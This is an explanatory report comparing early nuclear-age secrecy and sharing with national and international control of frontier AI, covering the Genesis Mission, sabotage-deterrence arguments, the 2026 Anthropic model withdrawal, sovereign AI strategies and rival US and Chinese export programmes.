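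Roosevelt made a more generous promise at his home in Hyde Park in September 1944, when he and Churchill agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his administration and died the following April. In November 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum with Britain and Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

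The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, thought Britain had already earned its share. In a message of June 1946, reported in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, he said Britain had helped the American project "in the confident belief" that it would have free access to the results. Britain had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines.

American officials gave two reasons for breaking their promise to Britain. They said that reactors in Britain would be exposed in a future war, and that a new bilateral deal might embarrass the United States at the United Nations, where it was about to propose international control of atomic energy.

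In August 1946, Congress ended most of the remaining cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act. The original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but in February the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist. Legislators changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and disclosing restricted data could now carry the death penalty. They had never seen the Quebec Agreement, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no act if they had.

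### A state monopoly with a stated order of priorities

The US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) calls for atomic energy to improve public welfare, strengthen competition between private firms and promote world peace, but always subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It allows information about industrial uses to be shared with other countries once there are enforceable safeguards against destructive uses.

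The act made a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant able to make enough for a bomb. Previous owners of the material received compensation. The act also barred Americans from helping to produce it abroad. This was easier than nationalizing an AI laboratory would be, because the government had paid for almost everything it took over and had few shareholders to fight.

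Secrecy also caused problems at home. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a January 1946 military plan assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Few officials could think about international control before Hiroshima because few knew the bomb existed. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had spies inside the project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later worked on Britain's bomb too.

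### Whether exclusion made Britain build its own

On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, although the country did not have the money for the programme and the ministers responsible for spending were absent. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told the group that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

The American act does not seem to have driven Britain to this decision, which came five months later. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022) describes the decision as formalising what many people had assumed since August 1945. In September 1945, officials began contingency plans for producing plutonium. When Churchill told Parliament that November that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, nobody challenged him. Britain also announced its reactors before the Americans refused to help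 with them.

*UK governments and the British bomber-borne nuclear deterrent, 1945-1955* notes that historians have often traced the decision to a wish to remain a great power. Insecurity also mattered, because NATO was still more than two years away and no treaty obliged the United States to defend Britain.

Exclusion alone was not enough to make a partner build its own weapon, as Canada's case shows. Canada had taken part in the wartime project, its prime minister had signed the same memorandum in 1945, and the same act shut it out, but it never built a bomb. It had no empire to garrison and could expect the United States to defend North America in any case.

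Britain also kept its bombs after the United States resumed sharing in 1958. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he had wondered whether Britain needed "the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge without the weapons, but Cherwell persuaded him not to depend on the Americans. In 1954 his government chose to build a hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope of restraining the United States, whose talk of massive retaliation frightened British ministers.

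Exclusion probably affected how Britain built its bomb more than whether it built one. British engineers had to repeat work that Americans had already done, and Britain tested its first weapon only in October 1952. Without the refusal, British bombs might have come sooner and depended more on American designs.

Uranium was Britain's best means of regaining access. Under a July 1946 arrangement, Britain received half of the newly available ore, much of which came from the Belgian Congo. It accumulated more than it could use while American plants ran short. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of this supply, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for information in nine agreed areas. Fuchs's exposure in 1950 ended hopes of more. The full partnership resumed after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed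 Washington. An excluded ally that controls something scarce can bargain, but it may have to give up its say over how the project's owner uses the technology.

### The offer to the whole world

The Soviet Union had a small wartime bomb programme, which Stalin turned into a crash programme in August 1945. The historian David Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against their country. Stalin was reacting to a rival's weapon, and a share of cheap atomic electricity would not have removed that threat.

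In 1946 the United States nevertheless offered to give up its monopoly. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, drafted the plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical work. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous atomic work itself, since inspectors alone could not prevent cheating. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

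Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days with a different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would control the technology | An international authority that owned mines and dangerous plants | The authority for dangerous work, with private firms mining and refining | National governments, with two UN committees to oversee the agreement |
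| What would happen early on | The authority would start work before a phased American handover | A survey of resources, including those of the Soviet Union | All states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months |
| How it would deal with violations | A balance of plants among countries would limit the danger | Swift punishment that no state could veto | Each state's own laws, with the veto intact |

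Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Gromyko's proposal was no fairer, because it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

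Baruch and his critics spent much of their time arguing about the veto, which mattered little. If a state had broken the agreement and started making bombs, the others could have gone to war without the Security Council's permission.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote worthless. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered vital. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they thought it gave them diplomatic power and expected the monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

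A better American offer would probably not have persuaded Stalin to give up his bomb programme. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cites cables from his archive showing that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak, but the programme continued throughout. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either.

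The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. General Groves had believed the Soviets lacked good uranium and the industry to catch up quickly.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make sharing both easier and harder. Private companies lead its development, and it already has enormous civilian value, so there are more benefits to share. But AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops bringing a military advantage, whereas additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and strike back. Excluding other states could also work better with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on between one and three companies.

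### Secret and open science under one owner

The Manhattan Project left behind a permanent institution. Its laboratories passed to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947, and the US Department of Energy now has 17 national laboratories. At all but one, the government owns the site and equipment, while a university, company or consortium employs the staff and runs the laboratory under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 established the legal basis for this arrangement. It required contractors that produced fissionable material to accept frequent inspections and security rules, but research contracts could not stop scientists from publishing except where the law required secrecy.

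Secret and open science therefore have the same owner. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons, while Fermilab studies particle physics and publishes its results. Some laboratories do both kinds of work. Livermore's giant laser, for example, helps maintain warheads without test explosions and supports research on fusion energy. Outside scientists, including many foreigners, can apply to use much of the open equipment, usually for free if they publish what they find.

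The arrangement has served both Americans and the wider world, although not on equal terms. Foreign scientists benefit as guests, without the votes that member states have at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Since 2025 Congress has generally barred Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories, and scientists from those countries had no way to challenge the decision.

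A frontier AI laboratory would be harder to run this way. Knowledge about neutrinos is of little use to a bomb designer, so Fermilab can publish it safely, but the same AI model might help a biologist design a vaccine and help an army plan an attack. The planners of 1946 faced a similar difficulty with reactor fuel. They hoped scientists could "denature" it, making it useless for weapons while still good for electricity, but the idea did not work. An AI laboratory could withhold its newest models and offer the world weaker or restricted ones, but foreigners would receive only what the host government considered safe for them to have.

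### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would not let a start-up build superintelligence. He expected a government AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Formal nationalization might be unnecessary, because the government could work with the laboratories much as it works with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. His main reasons were that companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that a weapon as powerful as superintelligence needed a proper chain of command.

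For the excluded states, Aschenbrenner suggested a close alliance of democracies to build superintelligence together, with the Quebec Agreement as a possible model. A wider group, including some non-democracies, would receive peaceful benefits if it gave up its own superintelligence projects. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent, because Britain contributed scientists and research, had two secret promises from an American president, and still lost access within a year of victory. British officials would have good reason to want a treaty ratified by Congress before they sent Google DeepMind's researchers to an American site.

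In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its leading recommendation (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in defence supply chains. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, this would have left the companies in private hands, with the state as a customer.

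Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but asks how to make a centralised project safer. The government would probably have to help protect the models, because RAND researchers have found that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing them. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to stop the project from training a new model. A separate division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for threats of military action. The project's leaders would also need a plan for using a decisive lead without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits this may be impossible.

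Barnett and Scher consider a national project too dangerous. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low, because a single secure project could keep dangerous models away from them. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control over AI and permanent authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are judgements about a project that seeks control over AI development worldwide. A project with a narrower aim might frighten other states less if they could verify that aim.

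### The Genesis Mission

The US government's actual programme is more modest. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directed Energy Secretary Chris Wright to find ways for agencies to work with outside partners that had advanced AI, data or computing power, according to GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*.

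The mission's declared beneficiary is the American nation. The US Department of Energy says the mission will use "Super Intelligence" for energy dominance, scientific discovery and national security, and deliver "tangible benefits for the American people". It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

Laboratories that promise to benefit humanity have nevertheless joined the programme. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the first 24 partners, alongside xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. A company can supply tools to a national programme without changing its own mission. Cures or materials from the programme could help people anywhere, but the government decides which problems the programme works on.

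In February 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) created a consortium to organise these partners. It includes all 17 national laboratories and five sites belonging to the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, according to the department's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments*. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reports that a first round of funding gave 342 organisations access to a shared research platform.

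Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its reputation for urgency and its choice of laboratories. It has many public partners, and it applies AI to science, whereas the Manhattan Project built the central technology itself. Private companies still own the frontier models, and the partners' commitments of $800 million are small compared with OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. However, Genesis brings secret and open science closer together. The US Department of Energy explains that the project's data team combines material from the department's civilian and nuclear-security sides. A model trained on both would be difficult to share with foreigners.

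Other governments had similar plans before Trump signed the Genesis order. In August 2025, China's cabinet called for more use of AI in scientific research, and the European Commission launched its own AI-for-science programme early that November, so neither could have been a response to Genesis. Governments that see the same technology may adopt the same policy even when no one has excluded them.

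### Whether rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance

A rival that could not catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They objected that calls for an AI Manhattan Project assume China would accept permanent inferiority, or a serious risk of human extinction, without acting to prevent it.

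The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if one state sought dominance through AI, a rival would begin by spying and then move to covert sabotage, perhaps through an employee who damaged a model during training. If that failed, the rival could use cyberattacks against data centres or their power supplies, and finally missiles. Every major power would know that its own bid for dominance invited the same treatment, so none would attempt one. The paper calls this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments tell one another what would provoke an attack, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

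The comparison with nuclear deterrence is doubtful. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a state that relied on sabotage would have to decide how much AI progress justified an attack and act before its rival had done any harm. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Such preventive attacks could start the war that deterrence is supposed to avoid.

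Sabotage also requires good intelligence. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see much of what a project is doing now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they doubt this visibility will last. If a laboratory made its biggest advances through better algorithms, satellite photographs of its data centre would reveal little. A saboteur might also fail to learn whether an attack had worked, or find that the project had a copy of the model elsewhere.

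The early nuclear age supports these doubts. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had a strong interest in stopping the Soviet programme, yet it did not attack. It also did not know how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. The United States was ahead, and a state that expected to lose everything might take greater risks. But any saboteur would find it just as hard to judge when to act.

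A promise of universal benefit would do little by itself to prevent sabotage, because in this argument the rival fears what the leader could do, regardless of the leader's intentions. A national declaration could still increase the risk of sabotage by removing any doubt about whom the project was for.

### How China has answered, and the danger in talk of a race

Chinese officials have mostly answered American talk of a race by presenting AI as something that every country should share. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for AI dominance, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had told the World Economic Forum in January that a driver without working brakes could not accelerate with confidence. In Paris in February, Fu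 Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said that worsening relations between the two countries were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks.

These statements are weak evidence of what China is doing. A country that is behind in chips has an interest in condemning exclusion, and the message appeals to other governments that fear being left out. The Soviet Union also denounced the American nuclear monopoly at the United Nations while it hurried to build a bomb. Some Chinese companies have ambitions similar to those of American companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence, but this does not show that the Chinese government has a programme to build it.

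Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even if no government is racing. Such talk can create fear and make it harder for countries to discuss safety or cooperate. If it leads to a real race, developers may neglect precautions, the risk of conflict may rise, and power could become concentrated in the hands of any winner. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence and that American claims of one could become self-fulfilling.

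The Manhattan Project began with a mistaken belief about a race. Frisch and Peierls feared that Germany was already working towards a bomb, and the same fear drove the British and American programmes, but Germany's programme never progressed far. The fear was reasonable when Britain was at war and had little information. However, the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the bomb it produced led Stalin to speed up the Soviet programme.

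What happened next is harder for critics of race rhetoric to explain. After the war, most American officials were so confident of staying ahead that they worried too little about an arms race, which made them less willing to compromise on international control. Talk of an approaching race might have made them take the negotiations more seriously. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned Roosevelt and Churchill that secrecy would lead to an arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. He described a race that endangered both sides, unlike the 2024 Commission, which described one for the United States to win.

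## How states outside the leading projects pursue sovereign AI

Few governments could build a frontier model, and fewer would attack a rival's. The rest have to decide how much to rely on American and Chinese companies. OpenAI promises AGI to everyone, but a government that relies on that promise can still lose access if the host state orders the company to stop serving it. Such a government also has little say over the rules a model follows, and the model may handle its citizens' language or its law badly.

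Language is the easiest problem for companies to fix. OpenAI, for example, could train on more Indonesian text to compete better with SEA-LION, a Singaporean model that Yew and colleagues describe as outperforming leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. But more text would not let one model satisfy both South Korea and Japan about who owns the Dokdo islands, which both countries claim.

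### Foreign reactions to the June withdrawal

Foreign governments saw how quickly they could lose access when a US order against foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The order made no exception for allies. Two days later, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Politicians who agree on little else called for it too, from Gabriel Attal in the French centre to Jordan Bardella and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders on the far right (Shamir 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s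 Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

G7 leaders met in France the following week. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it refused. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential "should be available for all countries" but that Europe also had to catch up (The National, 2026).

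The G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, partly to improve those partners' cyber defences (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Brussels also negotiated directly with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own authority (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but on 1 July, the day the withdrawn models returned, the Commission said the invitation had still not led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

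*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that Europeans overreacted. On this account, US officials were responding hastily to an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and export controls were the only tool they had. Reiners adds that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better methods than stopping its most profitable companies from selling. This is a good argument about Washington's motives, but it is less reassuring to customers, because a hospital that loses a model during a working day has the same problem whether the supplier's government acted out of malice or haste.

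Europe already wanted independence before the withdrawal, and the Commission had published a package of measures for technological sovereignty earlier that month. The withdrawal gave the policy more supporters, but European experts still disagreed about what to do, and The Decoder noted that Europe lacked large data centres and the electricity to run them.

### Control by layer

Regnier did not say which kind of sovereignty Europe needed. A government can control one of the four layers (data, computing power, models and rules) and still depend on foreigners for the rest.

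| Layer | What a state can control at home | What it may still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where public records are kept and who may use them | Software to store and process them |
| Computing power | The site, the electricity and the machines | Chips, which American firms mostly design and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make |
| Models | A model that it has trained or downloaded | Programming tools, updates and better versions |
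| Rules | Laws on how people may use AI within its borders | Information from the supplier about how the model works |

The European Union is strong in rules but weak in chips and cloud services. A country with a large data centre but no officials able to assess what ran inside it would have the opposite problem. Tran (2026) argues in *Who Can Change Course?* that the real test is whether a government could change supplier without disrupting public services. To leave a cloud company, a ministry might have to rewrite its applications, move huge datasets, replace its login and monitoring systems, rebuild the models it had adapted and retrain its staff. Even with full legal authority over the service, it might never be able to afford the move.

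Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose two measures: the share of a nation's AI computing power that it controls itself, and the share of its frontier models, in each generation, that it built itself. A country that used nothing foreign would score 100% on both, however poor its AI was, so Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately. They compare AI with fighter aircraft, because a state that buys foreign jets depends on the maker for parts and replacements. The comparison suits models that a state can download, which keep working without updates, much as a jet keeps flying for a while after the maker stops sending parts. A government that uses a model over the internet, however, can lose it the same day the provider cuts off access.

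### A model of how open to be

Since no state controls every layer, each has to choose where to spend and how much foreign involvement to accept. *Sovereign AI*, which Shalabh Singh and Shubhashis Sengupta of the consulting firm Accenture wrote in a personal capacity, turns this choice into a planning problem. A government divides a budget among data, computing, models and norms, the last meaning local languages, values and priorities. Its capacity in data, computing or norms is:

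capacity = 1 − e^(−ax)

Here x is the money spent, and a is how well the country's institutions turn money into results. Returns diminish, so the first million buys more capacity than the tenth. Capacity in models follows the same curve, plus a bonus of θ × data × computing, because a model needs both. If θ is 0.4, a country with 0.5 in data and 0.5 in computing gets a bonus of 0.1, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.036. The government should keep funding each area until the next rupee would add as much sovereignty in one as in another.

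Openness, O, runs from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign networks. Its benefits grow more slowly as it rises, while the cost of exposure to foreigners grows steadily. The best level is:

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, and λp is the loss from exposure. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the government should choose whichever of 0 and 1 is closer.

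The paper suggests an α of about 0.7 for India. The other numbers here are invented. With g at 1, k at 4 and the cost of exposure at 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.35. If a shock like the June withdrawal led the government to double its estimate of that cost to 1, the best level would fall to 0.05. Partial openness is best only when the cost of exposure is between 0.24 and 1.2. The paper concludes that complete isolation and complete openness are rarely right, but this conclusion depends on quantities nobody has estimated.

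The paper finds that India has reasonable foundations in data and computing, has made some progress on norms and is weak in models. It recommends that India keep importing chips and taking part in foreign research, but run AI for sensitive public services in India, write exit terms into contracts and keep domestic substitutes for critical work. It also recommends adapting models for health and farming over pursuing a single frontier model. Programmes would have to meet a minimum return, derived from a 1987 estimate that each rupee of public money costs the economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. Officials would first have to set a rupee value for a unit of sovereignty to apply that test.

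Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have more money to spend and put a higher weight on sovereignty. The paper advises them, too, to accept foreign technology with safeguards, such as the assurance agreement between governments that accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. That advice is hard to reconcile with the formula, because raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 in the example above reduces the best level of openness to zero. Safeguards would have to reduce the harm from exposure by two-thirds to bring it back to 0.35. The Gulf states have opened widely to American suppliers, so they either trust the safeguards a great deal or expect far larger gains than India does.

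A more basic flaw in the model is that spending on computing raises the sovereignty score regardless of who made the chips. One Indian tender added 1,050 of Google's specialised processors, which the model would count the same as Indian ones.

### Four strategies compared

| Strategy | Money | Main outside supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public open model: Switzerland | At least 20 million francs, plus time on a public supercomputer | Nvidia | Apertus, which anyone can download |
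| Domestic developers: India | About $1.2 billion | Nvidia and Google, among others | Subsidised chips for developers, and new models from Sarvam AI |
| Domestic developers: South Korea | About $380 million for a model-building contest | Nvidia | Several large Korean models |
| Foreign capacity: the Gulf states | State-backed firms pay, with no single published total | Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft | Very large data centres, and some Arabic models |
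| Pooling: the European Union | About €30 billion planned | Probably American chip designers | Seven planned "gigafactories" |

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, at a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory spends. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak, and addressed legal concerns by leaving out websites whose owners had objected. Apertus trails the leading American models, but no foreign government can withdraw it, and a ministry in another country could use it on the same terms as a Swiss ministry.

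India and South Korea pay companies to build models. *Sovereign AI* reported in late 2025 that India had not yet produced a fully homegrown foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. The Indian company Sarvam announced two in February 2026. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some at each stage. In January 2026 it dropped the team from Naver, the country's largest search company, because part of Naver's model came from Alibaba's Qwen. The judges were strict about the origin of the model, but every team relied on American chips, since a Korean company can build its own model much sooner than Korea can replace Nvidia.

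The Gulf states have bought the most computing power. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI and the American software company Oracle to operate, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. These projects need chips that the US government can refuse to license. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Large data centres are also easy targets. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's drone attacks on data centres as one way an adversary can reduce a country's AI power.

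The EU wants its members to share the cost of AI gigafactories, large computing facilities that they could not easily afford alone. It originally planned for each to hold about 100,000 advanced chips, and in November 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of building seven. Sharing the cost gives a small member such as Estonia access to a facility it could not buy on its own, but 27 governments have to agree on where the facilities go and who uses them.

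All of these strategies depend on American-designed chips, so the important difference is what each country would keep if its suppliers withdrew. Switzerland would keep a working model, and South Korea would keep models and the engineers who built them. The United Arab Emirates would keep its data centres and its own Arabic models but could lose access to OpenAI's models.

Most of these programmes began between 2023 and 2025, after OpenAI had promised to benefit all of humanity. Governments evidently still thought they needed AI of their own. The promise probably did not provoke them into starting the programmes, because their concern was American dominance of chips, cloud computing and models, which would have existed under any mission statement.

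### Sovereignty as a product

Nvidia recognised early that this worry could increase demand for its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "every country needs sovereign AI", and Yew and colleagues count more than ten countries working with the company on such projects. Nvidia also provides training and software. Anyone can use its NeMo tools to build models, but an organisation needs a licence to run the tools in a finished service, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. A country with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year at that rate, and its engineers would learn to use Nvidia's products.

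Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, sell "sovereign" cloud services that keep European data in Europe. But the US CLOUD Act can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. France's digital minister complained in 2025 of "sovereignty-washing".

OpenAI for Countries goes further by offering the model as well as the machines. Its security terms open with OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, followed by a first principle to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". Nobody may access the company's models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval. OpenAI reviews the risks before each deployment of a new model and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. It also consults the US officials who run export controls.

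Each of these terms has a sensible purpose. A stolen model could help criminals or a hostile state, and a data centre abroad may be harder to protect. But together the terms leave the partner government in control of little beyond the site and perhaps the data. Its inspectors would need OpenAI's permission to examine the model. The government might receive a weaker version than American customers do, and could not insist on the newest one.

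A partner country may still think this is a good bargain. When OpenAI announced a project in Norway in 2025, it promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to the computing power. A country that built its own model would wait longer and probably end up with something worse. The agreement gives the partner capability, but whether that counts as sovereignty is an open question.

### The comparison with oil

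Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that British and American oil companies held in the Middle East in the twentieth century. A concession gave a company exclusive rights over a territory in return for royalties. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, calculated Iran's royalties with complicated formulas, and negotiations over the formulas drew attention away from who should control the oil. Companies also took local names and talked of partnership. One American company became the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, and hired historians to write about its part in building the Saudi nation. Oil companies trained local people mostly to be more productive workers, not to run the industry. When governments later took over the oil, many still needed foreign experts.

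AI companies also speak of partnership, train local developers and attach national names to foreign products. Yew and colleagues suggest judging the companies' claims by how much technology they transfer, especially whether local engineers learn skills they could use with another supplier's products. Yew and colleagues also want contracts to record the data that a country's people generate by using the system, since the supplier may gain as much from the data as from the fee.

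Iran's experience supports the warning about expertise. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, British staff left, the major oil companies boycotted Iranian crude, and exports almost stopped. A government that seized a foreign company's AI data centre could similarly be left with ageing chips and no new models.

Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies wanted something the host country already had, whereas AI companies claim to be bringing something. Saudi Arabia's bargaining position improved until it could buy all of Aramco, because the oil could not be moved and stayed valuable for decades. A country that hosts a data centre contributes land, electricity and money, which other countries can also offer, and the chips lose much of their value within a few years. Its bargaining position may never improve in the same way.

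In other ways the comparison is too gloomy. Oil concessions often lasted 60 years or more and kept competitors out, while a ministry can buy from several AI companies at once. Some AI models, unlike oil, can also be copied for free, so a government unhappy with OpenAI's terms can download Apertus or a model from DeepSeek.

### Rival offers from Washington and Beijing

The United States wants these governments to buy American AI. The International Trade Administration describes its export programme as a way to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The declared beneficiary is therefore the United States, and foreign buyers are supposed to gain as customers. Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November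 the Commerce Department chose 33 and renamed the programme "American SI Exports", for "Super Intelligence".

Each group has to offer a package covering everything from hardware to finished applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and that the chosen companies will get faster export reviews and help with federal financing. Foreign governments take part only as buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If that happens, buyers will get little that they could not have bought without the programme.

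Governments can join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia were among the first to sign in December 2025, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The United States announced a further expansion in June, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026), and the EU signed at about the same time.

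During the EU's membership negotiations, France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's chip-making machines. Those machines give Europe something scarce to bargain with, as uranium once did for Britain. But Reiners reports that the EU's negotiator, Roberto Viola, did not secure its main request, a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. The EU still joined within weeks of the order against Anthropic, so the withdrawal had not deterred it from cooperating with Washington.

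China describes its offer in universal terms. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to make AI safe and fair and develop it "to benefit all humanity" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The African and Asian members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

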